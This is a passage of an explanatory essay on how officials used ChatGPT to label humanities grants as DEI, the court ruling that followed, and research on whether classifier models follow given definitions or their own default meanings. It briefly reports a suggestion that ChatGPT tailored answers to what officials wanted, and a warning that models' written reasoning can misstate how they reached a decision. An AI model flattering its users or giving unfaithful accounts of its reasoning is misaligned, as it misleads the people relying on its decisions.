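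That short prompt contains several of the choices that shape a category. "At all" sets the threshold about as low as possible. The only permitted labels were "yes" and "no", so ChatGPT could not report that a description was too short to judge. "Relate to" covers projects that study discrimination, projects that campaign against it and projects that attack diversity policies. The prompt did not define "DEI", so its meaning came from ChatGPT's training. Experiments would be needed to tell whether a definition would have helped, but a definition alone would not have raised the threshold set by "at all".

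McMahon also writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did answer "No" to some descriptions. The phrase "at all" might explain many of the broad "Yes" answers even if ChatGPT did not tailor them to what the officials wanted.

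Two of the answers suggest what ChatGPT took "DEI" to mean by default. One grant was for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because recognising their contributions was in line with DEI principles. Another was for a programme in which veterans, serving soldiers and other residents of West Texas would read literature about war. ChatGPT answered "No", explaining "This initiative focuses on veterans." The descriptions differed in more than ethnicity, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the wider pattern. McMahon counted hundreds of explanations that rested solely on the race, sex or other protected trait of the people a project was about.

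### Manuscripts, plastics and the Uyghurs

One team planned to recover ancient writings ascribed to Moses that are not in the Hebrew Bible, including the Book of Jubilees and the Testament of Moses. The texts survive in damaged fragments, which the team would read by photographing them at several wavelengths of light. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI, with a one-sentence explanation that linked it to "Jewish thought".

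Whether that was a mistake depends on how DEI is defined. McMahon cites the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which defines DEI as a set of values and policies for making a group's culture fair and inclusive. Reading a damaged manuscript is not DEI in that sense. But when a lawyer asked Fox how he had decided what counted as a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". The Moses project meets that criterion, as would much of the humanities.

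The project "How the City Became Plastic" was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", with a one-sentence summary of the project and the tag "#DEI". The summary mentions the industry, city officials, waste management and infrastructure codes, but does not connect them with diversity, equity or inclusion. The answer was also almost 180 characters long, over the limit of 120. An official might have tried to classify the project under "environmental justice", a term in Order 14151, but Fox's prompt did not ask about that, and ChatGPT's answer did not name any community that the plastics had harmed. The answer looks like a plain error under any of the definitions at issue.

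A third grant supported a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The study documented surveillance, detention centres and restrictions on language and religion. ChatGPT classified this grant as DEI too. McMahon does not quote a reason but infers that it was "apparently" because the study concerned a threatened ethnic and religious group.

The "Yes" is easier to defend here than for the plastics project, because a study of a persecuted minority does relate to inclusion if the standard is "relate at all". The stronger complaint is that the category should not have decided the funding. Trump had ordered the end of DEI in American government programmes, and it is hard to see why a scholar should lose funding to study repression in China as a result. McMahon points out that both Republican and Democratic administrations, including Trump's first, had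 condemned the treatment of the Uyghurs.

### Whose idea of DEI

By the end of March, at least six ideas of what should count were in circulation.

| Whose | What it picked out | What followed for a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, in the statute | Significant work in the humanities, expressly including minority and tribal cultures | It could receive funding |
| The president, in the executive orders | DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology" | The agency should end it, as far as the law allowed |
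| NEH staff | A low, medium or high connection with the subjects of the orders | It went on an inventory |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | Words on the list, then anything that did not fit the administration's priorities | It went on the list to cancel |
| ChatGPT | Whatever it associated with "DEI" | It received a "Yes" and a reason |
| McDonald, the acting chair | Money that would advance a social or political point of view | It should end only if it did so |

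McDonald had the narrowest idea of DEI, though he did not oppose the review. He testified that the aim was to "start afresh" after the Biden years. But when lawyers showed him examples from the spreadsheet, he rejected several of ChatGPT's classifications. One project would have put African American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area online. ChatGPT had labelled it DEI for sharing "underrepresented voices", but McDonald did not think it was. Another would have found a way to digitise flap books, old volumes with parts that readers can lift. ChatGPT's reason was that the project would address a gap in current digitisation methods, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said that this "mischaracterizes the grant".

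McDonald and Fox also disagreed about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. Fox thought the film was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race", but McDonald did not. They did not dispute the facts of the film. Its subject was enough for Fox, while McDonald wanted to know whether the money would promote a view.

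Despite these differences, the view of the people who controlled the list prevailed without a discussion of what the president had meant. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear they were looking for any grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, not only those related to DEI.

### The merged lists and the notices

Fox combined the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers in one spreadsheet, which marked each grant "Yes" or "No" for DEI. He pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told McDonald where the explanations came from, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

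McDonald noticed that some of the explanations made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a project should keep its funding if the rationale itself showed that it had no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and kept only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McDonald could not explain why they had kept some projects and cancelled similar ones.

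Fox sent the notices from an address outside the agency. They were signed with McDonald's name, which someone else had typed. The version McMahon reproduces refers to the agency's "needs and priorities", the president's agenda and an order to shrink the bureaucracy. It does not mention DEI, ChatGPT or any fact about the particular grant.

The Whaling Museum & Education Center, for example, wanted to build an exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton. The project description mentioned an "inclusive" experience, which ChatGPT called "aligned with DEI principles". The museum might easily have shown that the word referred to visitors, but nothing in the notice indicated that the word had mattered. Agency staff could not have helped much either, since the agency's chief information officer told one grant holder that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

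### From 27 documents to 3,700

The grant holders sued in May 2025. In July, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations, before she knew of ChatGPT's role. The government then produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, as the record of its decision. None of them showed who had chosen the grants, how they had chosen them or what they had read.

An American court reviewing an agency's decision is supposed to see everything that the decision-makers considered. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the 27 documents were far from a complete record, ordered the government to complete it and let the plaintiffs question witnesses. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that keyword searches and ChatGPT had been used. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the original record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

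Cavanaugh and Fox testified on 23 and 28 January 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). On 6 March the court released the staff's ratings and DOGE's own DEI spreadsheet, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*, a statement from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. A grant holder who had not followed the lawsuit could therefore read the reason for the label about eleven months after losing the money.

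Some evidence may be permanently lost because the officials used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon denied the plaintiffs' request for sanctions because they had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

Using ChatGPT may have made the case easier to prove. Fox asked it for an explanation with every answer, so the spreadsheet contained a written reason beside hundreds of labels. Two officials skimming more than a thousand descriptions themselves would probably not have written down so many reasons, or such revealing ones.

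### "It was ChatGPT"

In court, the government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step" that he had used to highlight how a grant might relate to DEI.

McMahon rejected the argument, holding that once the government adopts such labels in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing cases invented by an AI, and who could equally blame the AI. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, supplied the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which he had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox also defended the labels under oath, agreeing, for example, that a film about Jewish women in slave labour during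 the Holocaust was DEI because it focused on Jewish cultures and on women's voices.

This makes the government responsible for the label, at least in this court, but the label's meaning is not the government's in any other sense. Fox admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT understood "DEI", so DOGE was responsible for a definition that none of its officials could have stated. That seems right, because if deployers could avoid responsibility by not asking how a model applies a term, they would have a reason never to ask.

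### The three grounds of the ruling

McMahon held first that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". McDonald claimed to have been "the final decider", but his email and the rejection of his advice persuaded McMahon that he was not. This ground does not depend on ChatGPT, because officials without authority would have acted unlawfully even with an excellent definition of DEI.

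The second ground was freedom of speech under the First Amendment. The government may decide what it says, but when it funds the speech of private people, it generally may not penalise them for their opinions. Lawyers call such penalties viewpoint discrimination. McMahon found that NEH grants fund private speech, partly because the agency's terms require a statement that the views in the work are not necessarily the agency's. She also treated DEI as a viewpoint, following an appeals court in *Thakur v. Trump*, a similar case brought by University of California researchers. The appeals court noted that the government did not dispute ending the grants in that case because they promoted DEI, accessibility or environmental justice.

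The government replied that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. It relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed rules that kept abortion out of federally funded family planning projects. McMahon answered that Congress had written that limit into the law, and that the official Congress had authorised applied it in advance. Congress had set no such limit on DEI in the humanities, and DOGE acted after the agency had made the awards. She found a further violation because the officials had singled out "Biden Grants", the title of Cavanaugh's list of 1,295 grants, which he had sent on the day of the first meeting. That finding covered the cancelled grants that nobody had marked as DEI.

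The finding of viewpoint discrimination covers the Boston Symphony Orchestra, even though it only wanted to digitise tapes of old concerts. ChatGPT had classified that project as DEI for "sharing valuable cultural heritage". The government's reason for acting is what matters, even if it was wrong about the person. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), which McMahon cites, the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they mistakenly believed he supported a candidate for mayor.

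The third ground was equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment requires of the federal government. Under strict scrutiny, a government classification by race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government denied that it had used protected characteristics and asked for a much easier test, whether its actions had a rational basis. McMahon pointed to the keyword list and to the explanations that cited only a group's identity. She held that the terminations failed both tests, since the race of the people in a history book is not evidence of waste or a lack of merit.

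This is perhaps the most debatable of the three. The precedents McMahon quotes mostly concern people the government treated differently because of their own race, while Fox's searches sorted projects by subject, so a white historian could lose a grant for a book on Black history. McMahon treats classifying subjects by race as a racial classification, and a higher court might want more argument for that step.

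The ruling also bears on the difference between challenging how a label was applied and challenging the category itself. The government argued that the grant holders could not sue as a group, because the court would need to check whether each project really was DEI. That would have turned the case into more than a thousand challenges to how the label was applied. McMahon certified the group anyway. "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct", she wrote, because the label led to termination either way. The plaintiffs won by challenging the category, so the ruling protects projects that plainly fit the label as much as it protects the whale skeleton project, and no court had to define DEI project by project.

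McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately, because claims for payment under a contract may belong in a different court. The NEH can still set new priorities for future grants if it stays within its statute and the Constitution.

### The appeals

Two disputes have gone to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York. The Constitutional Accountability Center lists the equal protection question as one the court "is considering", so the court could still reverse McMahon's ruling on that point.

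The plaintiffs brought the other appeal, which challenges McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims about closed offices and programmes at the NEH. They filed it on 1 August that year, and the appeals court declined in September to speed up the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ACLS gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument. The appeal concerns the agency's future rather than the cancelled grants, and it will not decide whether the use of ChatGPT was lawful.

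### Senator Cruz's list

Before DOGE, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee, under Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, had used keywords to look for DEI. For an October 2024 report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, they searched the descriptions of its grants for words they associated with DEI and sorted the results under five headings: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. In February 2025 Cruz released the list of more than 3,400 grants, worth over $2 billion, which he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda".

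ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, then used a language model to examine the list. In a prompt quite unlike Fox's, it told the model to suggest why the committee might have flagged each grant, quote the words that supported the suggestion, and leave the answer blank if the reason was unclear. Journalists checked the results before publishing. One grant was for research on the evolution of mint plants. Its description contained "diversify", about the plants, and "female", about a young scientist the project would support. Another was for a device to treat severe bleeding, and its description contained "victims" and "trauma".

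Such examples show that the list contained errors, but not how many. For *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* (2025), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander read a random sample of 100 grants from the list. He judged about 40 to be "woke", 20 borderline and 40 not woke. With a sample of that size, the share of woke grants in the whole list could plausibly be from 30% to 50%, or roughly 1,000 to 1,700 grants. Alexander relied on his own idea of "woke", and another reader might have judged some grants differently, especially the borderline ones.

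If Alexander's count is right, Cruz's staff were wrong about a large part of their list, but they also found more than a thousand grants that a reader with no stake in the dispute would call political. Many of the mistaken entries were ordinary science with a sentence about helping women or minorities. Applicants had learned to include such sentences because the NSF asks them to describe the wider benefits of their work, and the committee's search picked those sentences up. This is a small example of Hacking's looping effect, in which people adapt to a classification and change what it measures.

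### The case that the grants were political

Opponents of DEI can argue that a bad search is no evidence that there was nothing to find, without defending how the whale skeleton was classified. In Executive Order 14151, Trump accused the previous administration of forcing DEI into "virtually all aspects of the Federal Government". If so, taxpayers have been funding one side of a political dispute, and a president who campaigned against DEI has a mandate to stop the funding. In court, the government added that it wanted to reward merit, end preferential treatment and cut waste. It quoted Justice Rehnquist, who wrote in 1983 that a change of administration is a reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its programmes.

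McMahon's own reasoning gives this argument some support. She rules for the plaintiffs on free speech partly because DEI is a viewpoint. If it is, work that promotes DEI promotes a view many citizens disagree with. She also calls "particular regard" for underrepresented groups "the hallmark of DEI". A critic can fairly reply that the agency was never neutral, because Congress had told it to favor one side.

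The officials selected grants by subject, which does not show what view an applicant held. A historian can write about the Colfax Massacre without recommending any present-day policy. To find out which applicants were arguing for something, Fox and Cavanaugh would have had to read the applications. McMahon found no evidence that they compared the merit of any projects or identified a better applicant who had lost out. Saving money was a separate aim, and Cavanaugh told the plaintiffs' lawyer that he did not regret the lost income because reducing the deficit was more important. But that is a reason to cut grants in general, not to pick out those about Black or Jewish history.

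The other difficulty is the statute. Rehnquist immediately added a condition that the government left out, which is that the agency must remain "within the bounds established by Congress". A president who thinks those bounds already favour one side can ask Congress to redraw them. Congress could remove the words about underrepresented scholars, or forbid the agency to fund the promotion of DEI. The courts might still object to such a law on free speech grounds, but legislators would at least have had to say what they meant by DEI.

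## Whose meaning a language model follows: experiments on labels and definitions

A definition of DEI helps applicants only if the model that sorts their projects applies it. Fox's prompt didn't define DEI, so ChatGPT used its default meaning. A more careful official might have included a definition. In 2026, several researchers tested whether models follow a definition given in the prompt or keep using their default meaning.

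### Deleting the definitions

Jev, a commercial model that came out in September 2026, was the first typed decision model. The user sends a model of this kind a case, a question and a list of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Each answer has a short name, called its label, and a definition of what it covers. For a company's billing department, the label might be "billing" and the definition "questions about invoices or refunds". The models are cheap to run, and their makers offer them for support ticket routing, content moderation and triage.

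The definition is the only place where a deployer can state a rule. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested whether the models use it. Jev's internals are secret, so they studied four open models that accept the same kind of request: three versions of LAYA, and VON.

They started with 833 items from three standard tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and varied the labels and the definitions separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for VON and for the version of LAYA built for typed decisions.

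| What the model received | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful labels with their definitions | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Meaningful labels, no definitions | 85.6 | 51.0 |
| Letters as labels, with definitions | 79.7 | 85.1 |
| Letters as labels, no definitions | 56.9 | 51.0 |
| Each definition under another answer's label | 13.6 | 85.1 |

Deleting every definition made no measurable difference to LAYA. The model could use definitions, since it got 79.7% right when the labels were only letters, but it hardly used them when the labels were meaningful. When a label and its definition disagreed, LAYA's answers followed the label, and it did much worse than with no information at all.

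On tasks like these, a model can usually ignore the definition and still classify correctly, because a label like "positive" is clear without one. Azizi and colleagues therefore built a second test, PolicyBench, from invented support tickets. Its rules, such as "escalate if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund", appear only in the definitions.

With the answers named "escalate" and "hold", LAYA got 74.2% of 3,500 decisions right. With the same answers named "A" and "B", it got 89.3% right, or about 530 more correct decisions. This is the more troubling result, because neither request contains a contradiction, yet an ordinary, sensible name was enough to make the model depart from the rule. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Swapping "escalate" and "hold" raised this version's accuracy to 83.6% but cut another version's from 79.1% to 53.0%, close to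 guessing.

### Why one system was unaffected

VON's answers did not depend on the labels. For one ticket, it gave the correct answer a probability of 91.41% under each of five sets of labels. A single expression in the code causes this. VON's software feeds the model only the definition and uses the label afterwards to name the answer, whereas LAYA's software writes each label in front of its definition and feeds the model both.

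To check this explanation, Azizi and colleagues changed that expression in both systems without retraining either. After they removed the labels from LAYA's input, it got 89.1% of the ticket decisions right whatever the answers were called. Adding the labels to VON's input reduced its accuracy on the standard tasks with mismatched labels from 85.1% to 22.8%. Nothing else about the systems changed, so this is strong evidence about the cause. It also counts against an earlier explanation by Sun and colleagues, who had found that renaming the answers changed Jev's decisions and attributed this to the component that restricts the model to a fixed list of answers.

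Hiding the labels lowered LAYA's accuracy on the standard tasks from 84.9% to 80.7%, because the labels in those tasks carried useful information. It also makes the deployer dependent on good definitions, and without any, VON does little better than a coin toss.

### A definition that contradicts its label

A typed decision model calculates a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. With two answers, scored z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/τ)), which depends on the scores only through their difference. The constant τ adjusts how confident the model is.

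Suppose a developer defines the label "positive" as "the reviewer disliked the film" and gives "negative" the opposite definition. The review reads "Two hours I will never get back", so the correct answer under these definitions is "positive". Suppose also that τ is 1, that the definitions put the correct answer 1 point ahead, and that the labels put it 3 points behind. The difference is −2, and the correct answer gets a probability of about 12%. If the developer renames the answers "A" and "B", the labels no longer contribute, the difference is +1, and the probability rises to about 73%.

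Laws and regulations often use an ordinary word in an unusual sense, although nobody would write definitions like those on purpose. The city that gives grants to crowded homes might offer a model two answers, "crowded" and "not crowded". If its written definition counts only parents and their children, the family of six is "not crowded", although most people would call six people in two bedrooms crowded. A model that follows the label instead of the definition would award a grant that the definition rules out.

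If the city adopted the narrow rule openly, a model that followed the label instead would depart from that rule without anyone having decided that it should. Some readers will prefer the answer based on the label here, but the same fault could just as easily deny a grant to a family that the rule includes.

### How far the result extends

The effect also appears in ordinary language models, which developers can use as classifiers by measuring the probability the model assigns to each label as a continuation of the prompt. When letters replaced the meaningful labels, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 78.9% to 90.9% on the tickets, and a Mistral model of the same size rose from 72.3% to 87.7%. A Llama model gave nearly the same answer to every ticket when the labels were letters, so its result is weak evidence either way.

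The results depend on whether the model writes out its answer, as ChatGPT does. When the same Qwen model did so, it scored 93.0% with meaningful labels and 95.1% with letters. Most of the loss in accuracy disappeared, though accuracy still fell to 79.3% when the labels were swapped. These are small models working on artificial tickets, and a much larger model may well do better.

The experiment therefore cannot show that a definition would have failed in Fox's prompt, because ChatGPT wrote its own answers there and "DEI" appeared in the question, not as the name of an answer. The experiment does show that a deployer cannot assume a definition works just because the request includes it.

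Two common precautions did little to help. Adding a sentence that told the model the labels were arbitrary improved LAYA's accuracy on the tickets by 1.4 percentage points, while replacing the labels with letters improved it by 15.1. Many deployers also accept a model's high-confidence decisions and send the rest to a person. On the standard tasks with ordinary labels, a correct answer from LAYA had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 81% of the time. With mismatched labels, this fell to 24%, so an office that relied on confidence would have been more likely to review a correct decision than a wrong one.

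Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question twice, changing only the labels, and comparing the probabilities. If they differ, the labels are affecting the decision. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers or having access to the model's code, so even the customer of a closed system can run it.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the model has understood the question. When the researchers put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, the probabilities from all four typed models barely changed, so answers that had been right became wrong. The accuracy of VON, which is unaffected by labels, fell from 73.8% to 26.3%. A benefits office that asked such a model whether it was false that a claimant qualified could get the opposite of the right answer.

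### Classifiers that read a written policy

Online platforms face this problem on a large scale, because each has its own rules about what users may post. Older moderation models such as Llama Guard came with a fixed list of harms that their developers had chosen. Newer ones take the deployer's own policy as part of the prompt. The best known are the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download. Given the policy and a piece of content, the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. To change a category, the deployer edits the policy instead of retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when the subject is nuanced, when there are too few examples to train a dedicated classifier, and when speed matters less than explainable labels.

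OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every one. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for a system OpenAI uses internally. The test is demanding, because a model can be fairly accurate on each policy and still score low. With five policies, for example, a model that got each one right 86% of the time would score only about 47%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot work out the accuracy on a single one.

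*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, paired each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies and asked models to list the rules each conversation broke. The first policy contained about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions. The third restated everything in a fictional framework whose concepts the policy defined, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the list was exactly right.

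| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

OpenAI's policy-reading model could barely handle a whole policy when the rules affected one another. It did far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy relevant to that rule. A deployer with a complicated rulebook could do the same, but someone would have to decide which parts are relevant to each rule.

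The last column comes closest to testing definitions, because a model has no default meaning for an invented word. Even the strongest models usually failed there, though part of the drop may come from those policies being longer and containing more rules. Errors in the answer key could also lower scores. Other language models wrote the policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote, and experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they checked. If 2% of the individual rule labels were wrong at random, more than a quarter of the cases with 16 rules would have a faulty answer key. The comparison between columns is more reliable than any single percentage, and models released since June 2026 may score higher.

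On independent rules, Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched words in a conversation without checking who had said them or whether the speaker agreed. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot's mention of a prohibited claim as an endorsement, even when the chatbot was denying the claim. Fox's keyword search of the humanities grants had the same weakness.

A model's written reasoning also does not prove that it followed the policy. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were asked to interpret. A person given this reasoning would have to compare it with the policy to know whether the decision was based on the policy.

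The alternative is to train the policy into the model. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a moderation model of this kind, which reads no policy when it runs. On its makers' own benchmark, it beat seven open models that used about 2 to 14 times as much computing per item. The makers also compared it with other classifiers on public benchmarks, but first removed the items whose labels conflicted with their policy. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalizing a model for applying a different rule, but the resulting scores measure performance under one company's idea of harm. A deployer who disagrees with that idea also can't change it by editing a written policy, as they could with a model that reads one in its prompt.

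### When an instruction meets a strong default

Moral dilemmas show how much the result depends on the model. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the summary of a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim. They gave models problems like the trolley case, in which someone can save several people by causing one death, and compared the models' decisions with those of human participants. They then instructed the models to decide on particular moral grounds.

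GPT-4 decided by adding up harms and benefits, and instructing it to decide by moral duties instead had almost no effect. OpenAI's o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two approaches when asked to. Of four models from other companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human decisions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo leaned strongly towards adding up harms, and instructing them otherwise had little effect.

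Most of these models are old or small, and few officials will ask a model about trolley problems. But a legislature that tells officials to respect a right regardless of the consequences is giving much the same instruction that GPT-4 did not follow. Anyone deploying a model has to check whether it follows such an instruction, and check again when the supplier replaces it.

### A keyword list and 959 research proposals

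Deployers can also define a category in their own terms by listing the words that signal it. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared this old method with a language model on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India, from which a committee had chosen 323 for expert review. The programme favoured policy research over technology research. The keyword method sorted proposals by matching them against word lists that people had written to reflect those priorities. The language model received a prompt describing the programme's themes and classified each proposal as fitting them or not.

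| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices that it kept | 255 of 323 | 148 of 323 |
| Committee's choices that it rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejections that it kept | 115 | 96 |
| Agreement with the committee overall | 80.9% | 71.7% |

The language model would have rejected more than half of the proposals the committee wanted. It agreed with the committee 71.7% of the time overall, only 5.4 percentage points more than a program that rejected everything would have (66.3%). Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting a proposal is the worse mistake at this stage. Experts can reject a weak proposal later, but they never see proposals that the screening has removed.

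The comparison was not quite even. The researchers added fixed rules that excluded proposals from the language model's selection if they contained phrases outside the programme's scope, and those rules may have caused some of the model's 175 mistaken rejections. They also do not describe using a separate set of proposals to develop the keyword lists, so the lists may fit these 959 unusually well. They do not name the model, and a better one with a fuller description of the programme might reverse the result.

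Still, the result usefully balances the example of Fox's keywords. People who knew the programme's purpose wrote the Indian lists to find proposals on a subject, which keywords can do fairly well. Fox used his list to make a political judgment about projects he had not read. A rejected applicant could also ask to see a keyword list and point to the missing word, which Nagarajappa and colleagues count as an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

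### What models assume about trees and persons

When a deployer supplies no definition, the classification depends on the model's default meaning, which few studies have measured directly. The best-known attempt is partly a thought experiment. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a lone trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), Nava Haghighi had pictured a tree with roots. When she added to her prompt that she was from Iran, the model produced a tree with stereotypical Iranian patterns in a desert, still without roots. A request in Persian did not produce roots either. They appeared only after she wrote that everything in the world is connected.

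Most trees look rootless to a passer-by, so an image of a tree without roots is not a mistake, and roots are unsurprising when the prompt is about connection. More interestingly, the user's nationality changed the decoration but not what counted as part of the tree. A user who got the Iranian patterns might think the model had taken a different outlook into account.

The researchers then put 14 questions to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard. Some of the answers to "What is a human?" included a caveat that definitions differ across cultures and disciplines, but every definition started from the human as a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers explicitly told it to consider non-Western views. The chatbots also tended to name Western schools of thought individually but group others under headings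 such as "Indigenous ontologies".

Haghighi and colleagues asked each chatbot each question only once, and the chatbots are now several generations old. They present the exercise as a way to raise questions rather than as an audit, and it is best read that way. It does suggest that more varied training data would not be enough, because the models could already describe the alternatives on request, but those alternatives did not affect their ordinary answers.

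A default of this kind can matter once it is part of a larger system. The same researchers examined Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters run by a language model. The program selects which memories a character recalls partly by having the model rate each event's importance. Under the model's default meaning of "important", breakfast alone in one's room scores low and a romantic breakup scores high. The designers' choice of what to record excludes dreams and visions, which many traditions consider important.

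### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Surveys offer more systematic evidence about defaults because researchers can put the same questions to models and to people. Early studies found a Western slant. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which GPT models answered the World Values Survey most like people in countries culturally close to the United States, and extends the finding to models from Chinese developers.

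In June 2026 *The Economist* gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers have conducted in more than 100 countries since 1981. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article, the magazine used questions that are especially good at distinguishing people along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security and survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, far from the populations of most countries.

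The models also differed from one another, but not by nationality. The investor Tunguz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost identical, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model were at opposite ends of the secular scale. Tunguz attributes the similarities to shared training data and similar workers labelling it, and the differences to developers' choices in later training. This explanation is plausible, but a chart of the results can't confirm it.

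*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) examines the cause more closely. The researchers gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The first has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 5,171 people. The models as a group scored below the human average on all four scales. Rewording the items hardly changed the scores, so the models were probably not just repeating memorised answers.

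The researchers also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one from before and one from after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version answered within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", and the later one fell below it. Training a model to look out for harmful requests might lead it to describe the world as more dangerous, but one pair of models is not enough to establish that. Developers publish rules about how their models should handle contested subjects, but these rules do not cover most of the questions in these questionnaires. The human participants were mostly American and chose to take part, so "below the human average" means below the average for that group.

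The second questionnaire has 42 questions about topics such as human nature, authority and justice, with 119 possible positions. All eight models agreed completely on 53 of these positions, including that the social and political order is unjust. Only the two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, endorsed collectivism. The developer's country may therefore make some difference, at least on a question where one would expect it to.

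Deployers can shift these answers without meaning to. The single instruction "You are a tax accountant" moved the models' answers towards accepting hierarchical authority and towards a human-centred view of nature. Starting a prompt with "You are a benefits officer" may have a similar effect, though the study didn't test this.

### Whether survey answers predict decisions

A critic can object that none of this matters for sorting grants or claims. People often act against what they tell pollsters, and a model's answer about whether the world is safe may have no connection with how it classifies a household. The tree study gives this objection some support, since its chatbots could describe several conceptions of a human being when asked but relied on one of them everywhere else.

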